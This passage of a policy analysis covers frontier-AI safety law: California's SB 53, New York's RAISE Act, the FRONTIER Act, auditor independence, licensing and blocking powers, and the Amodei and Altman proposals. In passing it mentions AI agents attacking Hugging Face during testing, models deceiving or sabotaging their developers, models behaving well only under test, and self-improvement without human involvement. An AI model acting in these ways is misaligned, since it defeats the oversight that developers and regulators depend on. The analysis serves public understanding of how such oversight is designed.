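An earlier, stronger version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030. It would also have let the Attorney General update the definitions, but the legislature removed that power, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The California State Assembly recorded the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, as an opponent and Anthropic as a supporter. Reason Foundation's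 *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the final law as better than SB 1047 because it leaves room for experiment while giving the state data on emerging risks.

### What the first year showed

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, call SB 53 a critical first step. They see the evidence it produces as a way to ease the dilemma of regulating too early or too late. (After finishing their work on the report, one writer joined the California office that receives incident reports and another joined Anthropic.)

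The report says California still needs better ways to evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents, and a way to deal with AI systems that automate AI research. It also describes some basic questions as unresolved, including how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports.

The attack on Hugging Face shows why incident reporting needs work. It was the most serious known failure of control during the act's first year, yet OpenAI may have had no duty to report it to California. Nobody died or was injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. That leaves only the clause on deception, which requires the model to have deceived its own developer, and lawyers could dispute whether the agents did. The developers told the public a good deal about the 2026 break-ins anyway, but a less open company could have read the definition narrowly and stayed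 silent.

An early test of the framework duty came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that the company treated as high-risk for cyberattacks. The group said OpenAI had not applied the safeguards its own framework required against such a model deceiving or sabotaging its developer. According to Fortune, OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. Outsiders could make a precise accusation from published documents alone, which they could hardly have done before, but they couldn't settle it because the company had written the standard itself, in vague terms. thezvi's complaint that Anthropic wrote one document for California and follows another points to the same weakness.

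No official count of incidents exists yet, but the act requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised yearly figures from 2027. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* predicts that the yearly updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports will create a continuous feedback loop. The office's figures should give a first indication of whether they do.

On 18 November, California Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations to require independent testing during AI training, development and deployment, and to widen incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature would have to enact the recommendations.

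### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act repeats most of SB 53 but shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. It assigns oversight to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and large developers must register with that office. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 requires an independent third party to audit large developers from 2028. Until then, no American law requires anyone outside a frontier developer to check its safety claims, and a developer that voluntarily hires an auditor decides what the auditor may see.

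### What an auditor needs to see

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and to judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The access an auditor needs depends on the claim. To check that the grid model's filters work, an auditor has to attack the model with the filters on, and test it with them off to learn what the filters block. To check that thieves cannot easily copy the weights, the auditor needs security records and permission to attempt a break-in. To check that nobody inside the company uses the unfiltered model unsupervised, the auditor needs usage logs and private interviews with staff.

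Even with full access, a test gives limited assurance. Suppose the filters fail on a share q of attack attempts. The chance that n independent attempts all fail to get through is

(1 − q)ⁿ

and setting this equal to 5% gives q ≈ 3 ÷ n. An auditor who tries 3,000 attacks without success can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one attempt in 1,000 will succeed. If criminals make 100,000 attempts, about 100 of them could still work. The calculation also assumes that the criminals are no more inventive than the auditor.

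To keep readers from treating every audit as equally reliable, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly facts about one system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Yes, as the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential access and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for leading developers |
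| AAL-3 | A fuller picture, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet |

The limitation in the last row is serious for severe risks, because the best audit now available may miss a dangerous result that a developer wants to hide. Audit conclusions also go out of date quickly, since a company can change a model or the software around it in a day. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. They would combine periodic deep reviews with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after a release or an incident.

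Audits also differ in what they certify. A compliance audit checks whether the company follows its own framework, while an adequacy audit checks whether the framework is good enough. A developer that promises to block 80% of attacks and does so passes a compliance audit, even if 80% is far too low. An adequacy audit is far more useful, but the auditor needs a standard set by someone else.

### Licensing competing verifiers

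Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI alignment and legal design, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a way to supply such auditors in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk. It then licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve that outcome. Every covered company must hire one of them but may choose which. The government checks the private regulators and withdraws the licence of any that fail. Competition should reward those that find cheaper and better methods, and private firms can pay technical experts more than a government agency can.

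California has adopted part of this idea. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. Random Lengths News reports that Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on both, and that Hadfield was one of his advisers on the November recommendations. Audits remain voluntary in California, so neither law yet creates the compulsory customers that a regulatory market depends on. An early version of SB 813 would have attracted customers by giving certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits, but it would also have made a lenient verifier more valuable to a careless developer.

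Outcomes are hard to measure for severe risks. A government can count how often certified cars crash. But if the yearly chance of an AI disaster is 0.1%, a verifier that does nothing to reduce it has a 99% chance of a clean record after ten years, and one that halves the risk has a 99.5% chance. Officials could not tell the two apart by their records, so they would have to judge each verifier's methods, which would require much of the expertise that the market was meant to supply.

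### When the company chooses and pays the auditor

A private verifier also has to please its customers. Before 2008, companies that put together mortgage securities could ask several credit-rating agencies for a preliminary view and then hire the one whose answer they liked. An agency that demanded better mortgages would have lost the business to a competitor. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's revenue from complex securities of this kind rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, or 44% of its total revenue that year.

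Poor models and the housing boom also explain the bad ratings, so the crisis alone doesn't show how much harm the payment system did. The early 1970s offer better evidence, because Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970 while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher while it alone charged issuers. Once Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

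Few frontier developers exist, so an AI verifier would depend heavily on each one. Suppose a verifier earns $5 million a year from each client and expects to keep each for five years. An honest bad report will certainly lose it one client, worth $25 million. A dishonest good report keeps the client unless somebody exposes it, in which case the verifier loses its licence and all its clients. With five clients it stands to lose $125 million, so honesty pays only if the chance of exposure is above 20%. With one client, dishonesty pays unless exposure is certain. (Reputation and conscience would shift these figures, and the arithmetic ignores both.)

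The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in western India. In Gujarat, plants with high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they chose and paid. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year randomised trial of 473 plants. The control plants kept the old system. For 233 treatment plants, the researchers changed four things:

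1. The trial assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. An independent team repeated a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. In the treatment group, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Some firms audited plants in both groups and reported more honestly in the treatment group, so the improvement came from the incentives, not from the choice of better auditors.

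The trial is strong evidence that the whole package works, but weaker evidence for random assignment or central payment alone, because the treatment plants got both, along with the repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney and compare readings, whereas two competent teams may disagree in good faith about whether the grid model could help an attacker. The dirtiest plants probably cleaned up because the regulator could punish them, so accurate reports about an AI model may achieve little unless a regulator has the power to act on them.

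Credit rating agencies nearly faced a similar reform. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to create a board that would assign agencies to rate securities, but the final law ordered a study instead, and the financial regulator never introduced such a system.

### Anthropic's evaluator rules

Anthropic's June 2026 framework would require a developer to engage at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the developer's most capable models and question the developer. It would then publish a review stating any disagreement with the developer's main claims. Confidentiality terms could protect trade secrets but generally could not stop the evaluator from publishing concerns, including concerns about the developer's conduct during the review. These are good rules because outsiders can learn a lot from a public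 review of a company's reasoning, as investors in 2006 would have from a review of the reasoning behind mortgage ratings.

The rules on who chooses and pays the evaluator are less strict. The evaluator must not have a financial interest in the developer, but the developer still chooses the evaluator and pays it unless a government sets up another source of money. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. It also suggests a shared industry fund. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be paid in ways that make them less dependent on the companies.

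The table compares the Gujarat reforms with Anthropic's framework and the main federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| Reform in Gujarat | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | An option | None; the developer chooses |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | An option | None; the developer pays, but not according to the result |
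| Repeat measurements | None specified | Officials may order an extra assessment to validate findings |
| Pay for accuracy | None; agencies might rate evaluators | None; a verifier can lose its licence if models it passed prove unsafe |

A legislature that took the trial seriously would make the first two options compulsory. They would help even if there were only three qualified evaluators. A developer would still get its favourite a third of the time, but it could not reward that evaluator with repeat business. The ratings also need improvement. Anthropic suggests judging evaluators on, for example, the rigour of their public reasoning, but that rewards persuasive writing as well as correct findings. The closest equivalent to measuring a chimney's emissions a second time would be for officials to plant known faults in a test model and count how many each evaluator finds.

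### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. It uses the same compute threshold as the states, 10^26 operations, and sorts developers by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

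A large developer would publish a framework, as in California, but it would have to meet federal minimum requirements. Each year the developer would also hire an auditor to check that the developer is following the framework. A very large developer would also need a licensed independent verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit the findings first. If the verifier decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to issue a new report within seven days.

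The bill closes two gaps in California's law. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with a cyber weapon, so a blackout would count even if a human attacker directed the grid model throughout. Its definition of an incident covers any loss of control, even if no one is hurt, so OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Anthropic's framework keeps the requirement of death or injury, which would exclude Anthropic's own break-ins. The maximum fine is again $1 million, but each day counts as a separate violation, so withholding a report for a year could cost $365 million.

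The standard for adequacy is less convincing. A verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose the grid model brings $30 billion in benefits and has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, so its expected harm is $10 billion. The model already meets the standard, so on a plain reading the verifier would have no reason to insist on the $3 billion precaution that would halve the harm. The test also depends on a probability that nobody knows, and it lets a private firm choose one.

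The bill would also make verifiers immune from lawsuits over disasters involving models they have assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations would take the work, since one lawsuit could destroy a small non-profit. But the immunity removes a reason for verifiers to be careful when the developer already chooses and pays them, and it would leave the threat of losing their licence as the main deterrent.

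### One national rule or a federal floor

Section 9 of the original bill would have banned new state duties in transparency, audits and incident reporting, making the federal rules a maximum as well as a minimum. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the section targets. States could still have regulated how people use AI, protected children and enforced general laws. California's whistleblower rules would probably have survived because they fall outside the three banned areas, which matters because the summary lists no federal equivalent.

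This was already narrower than the sponsors' first attempt. Their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have displaced state laws on AI model development for three years (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Representative Erin Houchin, a supporter, said the country should not fall behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Opponents included the AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of unions. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

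The argument against a patchwork of state laws is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general. Only three states have frontier safety laws, and they are nearly identical. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadline in both California and New York. Most of the 1,134 state bills counted by the trade group CCIA cover other matters, which section 9 would not affect. The argument is stronger for audits, because every extra team with access to a developer's weights gives thieves another way to steal them. Ten state audits could therefore make the grid model less safe than one good federal audit would.

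Under a federal ceiling, Congress would have to act each time a new risk appeared, and its record so far is poor. In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that companies would "almost certainly weaponize" preemption in court, Broadband Breakfast reports. A ceiling could also leave a gap in the rules. Developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks, so if state duties ended immediately, nothing comparable would apply in the meantime. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases.

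On 19 November Trahan proposed turning the federal ceiling into a floor, so that more protective state laws would stand. California's plan for compulsory testing would then be much more likely to survive. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide that a state law is "more protective". If California required yearly audits by state-registered firms, and federal law required continuous assessment by federally licensed firms, neither would be clearly more protective. Unless the bill gives the decision to an agency, developers and states will fight over it in court.

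Anthropic's framework takes a position between the two. It would accept preemption only under a federal law at least as strong as the strongest measures it proposes, and only for the specific functions that law covers. The July bill would not qualify because it contains neither the framework's whistleblower protections nor its duty to publish a risk report every six months.

The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined package ready for a vote in December. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes and that she might go ahead without him. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on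 3 January 2027, so one of them would have to reintroduce it.

Even in the new Congress, the Democrats' 56 senators will fall short of the 60 votes that most bills need, and President Trump could veto any bill that passes. A floor therefore needs Republican votes, and Trahan may have to offer something in return, such as a ceiling for audits alone, where duplication does the most harm.

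## Licences and the power to block a model

An audit that finds the power-grid model unsafe protects nobody if the company can release it anyway. Some proposals therefore let the government stop a release, either by withholding a licence or by using a power to block it. A company that needs a licence must wait until officials grant one, but a company subject only to a blocking power can release its model if officials do nothing.

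### Where a government can step in

Governments can license the developer, a training run or a release. They can also let the developer go ahead while keeping the power to stop the model later.

| Permission or power | What officials know when they decide | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for the developer | The company's record, staff and security | A dangerous model from a well-run company |
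| Licence for a training run | The planned size, data and safeguards | Abilities that nobody predicted |
| Licence for a release | Test results for the finished model | Theft, or harm during testing |
| Power to stop a model in use | How the model behaves with real customers | Harm it has already done |

Officials deciding whether to grant a release licence have good evidence because they can test the finished model. But a release licence would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which began during testing. A training licence would come early enough, but officials would have to decide before anyone knew what the model could do. In practice, they could check only the developer's plans for testing the model during training and protecting it from theft. The power to stop a model already in use works while the model runs on the developer's own servers, but it hardly works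 once the weights are public.

Refusing a licence also does more damage at each later stage. Suppose the company expects the grid model to earn $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day. If officials refuse before training, the company loses only a plan. If they refuse just before release, it has already spent billions on training. After release, hospitals and utilities may have built their own software around the model, so switching it off could do harm. Officials will probably be most reluctant to block the model at this last stage, when they know the most about it.

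### Approval as drug regulators practise it

Drug regulation is the usual model for a release licence. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call its general form approval regulation: a regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step. (Daniel Carpenter is the political scientist who also studied regulatory capture and drug-review deadlines.)

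A drug company tests a new molecule on animals, then on healthy people to see whether it is toxic, and then on patients to see whether it works. The regulator follows the trials as they happen. The company then submits a huge file of evidence and may not sell the drug until the regulator approves it. After approval, the regulator can still demand more studies, change the label or take the drug off the market.

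The tests and the veto strengthen each other. A company that needs approval has a reason to run its trials the way the regulator wants, and the trials give the regulator better evidence than the company's word. Carpenter and Ezell add that a drug company earns most from its newest products, so it wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. This incentive applies well to AI, where a model may be out of date within a year.

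### Why frontier models fit this system badly

The rest of drug licensing applies less well to AI. A molecule is the same in every pill, so regulators can combine the experience of thousands of patients. The grid model changes whenever its developer retrains it or a customer connects it to new tools. Officials would have to decide each time whether it was still the model they had approved. If every change needed fresh approval, the company would delay even changes that made the model safer, but if none did, the original approval would soon mean little.

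A regulator could approve a range of changes in advance and require a new review only when tests show that the model has gained a dangerous ability. This makes the exact definition of a "new" model less important, but it relies on the developer to keep testing.

Drug regulators also know roughly what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, and doctors can measure the damage well. A trial with thousands of patients will usually reveal a harm that affects one in 1,000, but there is no such sample of worldwide disasters. Carpenter and Ezell worry about harms whose probability nobody can estimate, and even more about harms nobody has imagined. Bank regulators failed to imagine a harm before 2008, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

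A regulator can, however, decide without knowing the probability of disaster. It can test whether the grid model can attack a substation and whether the safeguards hold, as in an if-then commitment. Such a test will miss harms nobody has thought of, but so will audits and disclosure rules. Carpenter and Ezell themselves warn against jumping from a horrific scenario to the strictest rule.

Carpenter and Ezell's other main concern is that many actors share the work of building and selling AI. A drug has one sponsor, and doctors and insurers largely control who gets it. With AI, one company may train a model, a second adapt it and a third sell it, and the seller may know least about it because the developer keeps the details secret. Thieves can also copy and run an unapproved model, whereas an unapproved drug does little harm on a shelf. By Carpenter and Ezell's count, American agencies employ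 more than 60,000 bank examiners, and no comparable workforce exists for frontier AI.

Supporters of licensing reply that frontier training needs enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, and that its cost may leave only a few developers to watch. Both points get weaker as training gets cheaper. The drug approval system also has more gaps than its reputation suggests. Five years after the FDA approved 2008's new drugs, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study them further.

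Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI, but they want governments to learn from other rules and improve the tests first. That order is sensible as long as the tests are ready before anyone builds the dangerous models.

### What a 60-day review could find

A 60-day review would delay about $3.3 billion of the grid model's revenue. The true cost could be lower, because the company would not pay to run the model during the review and customers could keep using the old one. It could be higher, because customers often gain more from a product than they pay for it.

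In return, the review could find dangerous behaviour that is reasonably common. If the model misbehaves in a share f of test runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| How often the model misbehaves | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 29.2% of runs | 9 |
| 1 run in 100 | 299 |
| 1 run in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 run in a million | About 3 million |

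The first row is the rate at which an early GPT-6 Astra completed simulated supply-chain attacks in the British government's tests. At that rate, nine runs would probably have been enough to expose this behaviour. Reviewers who can keep 500 day-long runs going at once will complete 30,000 in 60 days. They would then probably catch a fault that appears once in 10,000 runs, but would have only a 3% chance of catching one that appears once in a million. Customers who ran the model a million times a day would encounter the rarer fault about once a day.

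All of this assumes that testers recognise the behaviour and that the model behaves the same way once deployed. Carpenter and Ezell cite research suggesting that training may teach advanced models to behave well specifically during tests. More test runs would not solve that problem. A laboratory trial of whether the model helps novices make a pathogen could easily take longer than 60 days.

The review can still be worth its cost. A 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster is an expected harm of $10 billion, so a review that causes a $3.3 billion delay is worthwhile if it removes at least a third of the risk. If the review runs alongside the company's own final tests and adds only 20 days, the cost falls to $1.1 billion and the review needs to remove only 11% of the risk. Officials can therefore reduce the cost to the company, without lowering the standard, by starting tests before the model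 is finished.

### The grid model under five regimes

The existing rules and the main proposals differ in who makes the decision, what test they apply and how long they may take.

| Measure | Who decides | On what test | When | Appeal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Action is "necessary and appropriate" | At any time once the model is on the market | EU courts | AI Act, Article 93 |
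| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | The company | None published | Up to 30 days of early access | None needed for a voluntary scheme | MeriTalk |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | National Security Agency, under Commerce Department rules | Serious cyber threats, or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | 30 days before release, plus a possible 30 | None reported | MeriTalk |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Homeland Security Department | A covered incident | After the incident | None reported | Broadband Breakfast |
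| Anthropic's June framework | An agency, perhaps only through a court | One of four listed violations | Mostly after release | Fast court review | Anthropic |

**European Union.** Once the grid model is on sale, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask its provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can ask the provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal sets no separate test, although EU law requires any such measure to be proportionate. Except in urgent cases, the Commission must give the provider at least ten working days to respond. The provider can then challenge the measure in court, but it stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

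A provider that ignores the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. If the grid model brings in all the company's revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, or 11 days of sales. The Act gives the Commission power over models on the market, but no clear way to stop one that the company only trains or uses internally.

President Trump's June executive order on advanced AI security asks agencies to set up a scheme for early government access. According to MeriTalk, the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. The company could give officials 30 days with the grid model, delaying up to $1.6 billion in revenue, or give them no access. The National Security Agency (NSA) leads the group designing the scheme, and the White House has decided to keep the scheme secret, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government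 should answer* (2026). For the first eight weeks the process seems to have run informally, without published criteria.

The disclaimer protects developers less than it appears to, because a promise not to create one kind of licence does not remove powers that officials already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5. A secret scheme also leaves open the questions that the think tank CEPA raises in *AI vetting asking the right questions*: whether a company may ignore the results, who settles disputes, and what law could force a company to make changes.

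**The American AI Security Act.** Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced this bill on 10 November. The NSA would examine the grid model and the developer's safety tests before release, and again after any substantial modification. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. But it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so a first review could delay release by at most 60 days and cost at most $3.3 billion.

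The NSA's expertise in cyberattacks suits the grid model. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the necessary capacity and security clearances. The bill is less suited to loss of control, which MeriTalk does not list among the subjects of the review. An intelligence agency may also be unable to publish its reasons, and a company that cannot see them will struggle to challenge an unjustified recommendation.

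The **AI Kill Switch Act**, a bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. If an incident occurred, Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. The bill imposes no wait before release, so it would not delay any of the $20 billion.

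The penalty for defying an emergency order is up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast. The grid model brings in $55 million a day, so a company with running costs below 64% of revenue would make more by paying the fine than by obeying. Few companies would openly defy a government, and a court could presumably enforce the order, but a penalty that rises with revenue would be safer.

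**Anthropic's June framework.** In this proposal an agency could act if:

1. the company had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation;
2. its evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
3. the evaluator did not have enough time or access;
4. the company's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.

The agency could seek fines or stop the company from deploying further models until it corrected the violation. It could restrict a model already in use only in "extreme cases", so the grid model would usually stay on sale, though its successor might be delayed. The threat of delay gives a company with another model almost ready a strong incentive to comply, but it does little to protect against the model customers are already using.

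Anthropic appears to have lobbied for a narrower power. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* adds that the Commerce Department would effectively have been the only agency able to stop a model.

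California cannot yet stop the grid model. A state report of 16 November discussed emergency halts, but the legislature would have to create the power to order them. A halt in one state would also be awkward to carry out, because the company would need to separate Californian users from everyone else. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest in June.

### Amodei's five principles

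On 30 November Amodei went further than his company's June framework in what he called "an early outline" of legislation. He wants the law to do five things:

1. require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents;
2. require tests by the government or by organisations it licenses, with a power to block models;
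3. give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have;
4. impose a waiting period before a much more capable model can help improve its successors;
5. stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety has improved to match.

The second principle contains the biggest change. The remedies in the June framework were aimed at deployment, but Amodei now wants the government to be able to block internal training and internal use too. That power would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The test is also much broader, because an official would ask whether the model presents an "unacceptable risk to the public" instead of looking for one of four violations. Amodei wants "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", but he does not say what the process would be.

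The fourth principle deals with recursive self-improvement. Amodei worries that a model could build its successor without human involvement, which he says is not yet possible but may be soon. He suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the extra time would let researchers test the new model and improve security. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that companies could use the model for safety work in the meantime.

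Unlike a release review, this wait would not delay the grid model's $20 billion. The company could sell the model to utilities on the first day, and its engineers could keep using the previous model to develop the next one. The company would lose the extra speed its researchers could have gained from the new model.

The wait would apply only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so the definition of "significantly" matters. If the law counted a 10% gain on some test as significant, a developer could make five successive gains of 9% and be 54% ahead without ever waiting. Legislators could prevent this by requiring each model to be compared with the last one that completed a waiting period. Officials would also need to know which model the engineers were using, so the rule depends on the embedded evaluators or on reliable records.

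For the fifth principle, Amodei considered capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research. According to ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, he prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer rather than simply slowing it down. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and the essay suggests no values for them.

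### Altman's essay of the same day

A few hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its president. They want limits on how far superintelligent AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. They therefore want the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what the model is doing.

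To measure capability, they propose perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives a text of N tokens the probability P, then

perplexity = P^(−1/N)

and a lower figure is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Two models might both give a passage a probability of 2^(−300). If the first divides it into 100 tokens and the second into 125, their perplexities are 8 and about 5.3. The second model looks better, although both predicted the passage equally well. Regulators could correct for this by measuring the result per character, but perplexity also misses the gains a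 model makes by reasoning step by step. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, because they come from the company's internal code.

Altman and Brockman don't say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They describe shared standards among developers and give governments no specific role, whereas Amodei wants a law. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more concrete. It proposed an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Models below a significant capability threshold would have been exempt from licences and audits.

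Altman called the new proposal a "high-level idea" in his post and said its details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Until someone adds those details, the grid model's developer could release the model whenever it judged its own safeguards sufficient.

### Objections from both sides

Critics who fear government power dislike the veto itself. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam called the regulator the plan's single point of failure, according to Freedom Bunker. He complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. That is slightly unfair, since Amodei does ask for a defined process, but he gives it only one clause, which is very little for so large a power. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly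 reception outside Anthropic" on the right more generally.

Others think the proposals are too weak. Greg Casar, who co-sponsors the bill to ban superintelligence, responded, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). thezvi supports compulsory tests but notes that the major companies already test their models. He wants Amodei to explain how the tests would have "teeth". The power to block a model is the obvious answer, but it only works if officials are willing to use it against a product that earns $55 million a day.

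The most detailed criticism is the AI Futures Project's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026), which estimates how long each measure would delay two milestones.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Wait of 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

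These figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and they generously assume that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. By the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

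The group believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would require an international agreement. The group would pause AI research now and try to negotiate one. Readers who think alignment is an ordinary engineering problem will value a few extra months much more than Lifland does, so the dispute is about how hard alignment is.

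Even so, Lifland supports the power to block training and releases. He doubts any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he would rather officials made them than companies with a stake in the result. Google has released four frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic delayed its own training, which is some evidence for a rule that binds every company.

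### Legal limits on a blocking power

If officials cannot avoid using judgement, the law can at least limit how they use it. Anthropic's framework offers several limits that legislators could combine, and the American AI Security Act adds a deadline. Each limit prevents some abuses but also lets some dangers through.

A regulator that may act only on listed grounds cannot block the grid model because of its political answers or its developer's quarrel with a minister. But it also cannot act on a risk that legislators left off the list. Anthropic's version is stricter, because the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. If government engineers found a way to make the model attack substations and the evaluator had missed it, the agency would have to show that the evaluator lacked time, access or qualifications before it could block the model. This moves much of the decision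 to a private evaluator, whom the developer may have chosen and paid. A better rule would list the risks and require the tests to be published, but let officials act on their own test results.

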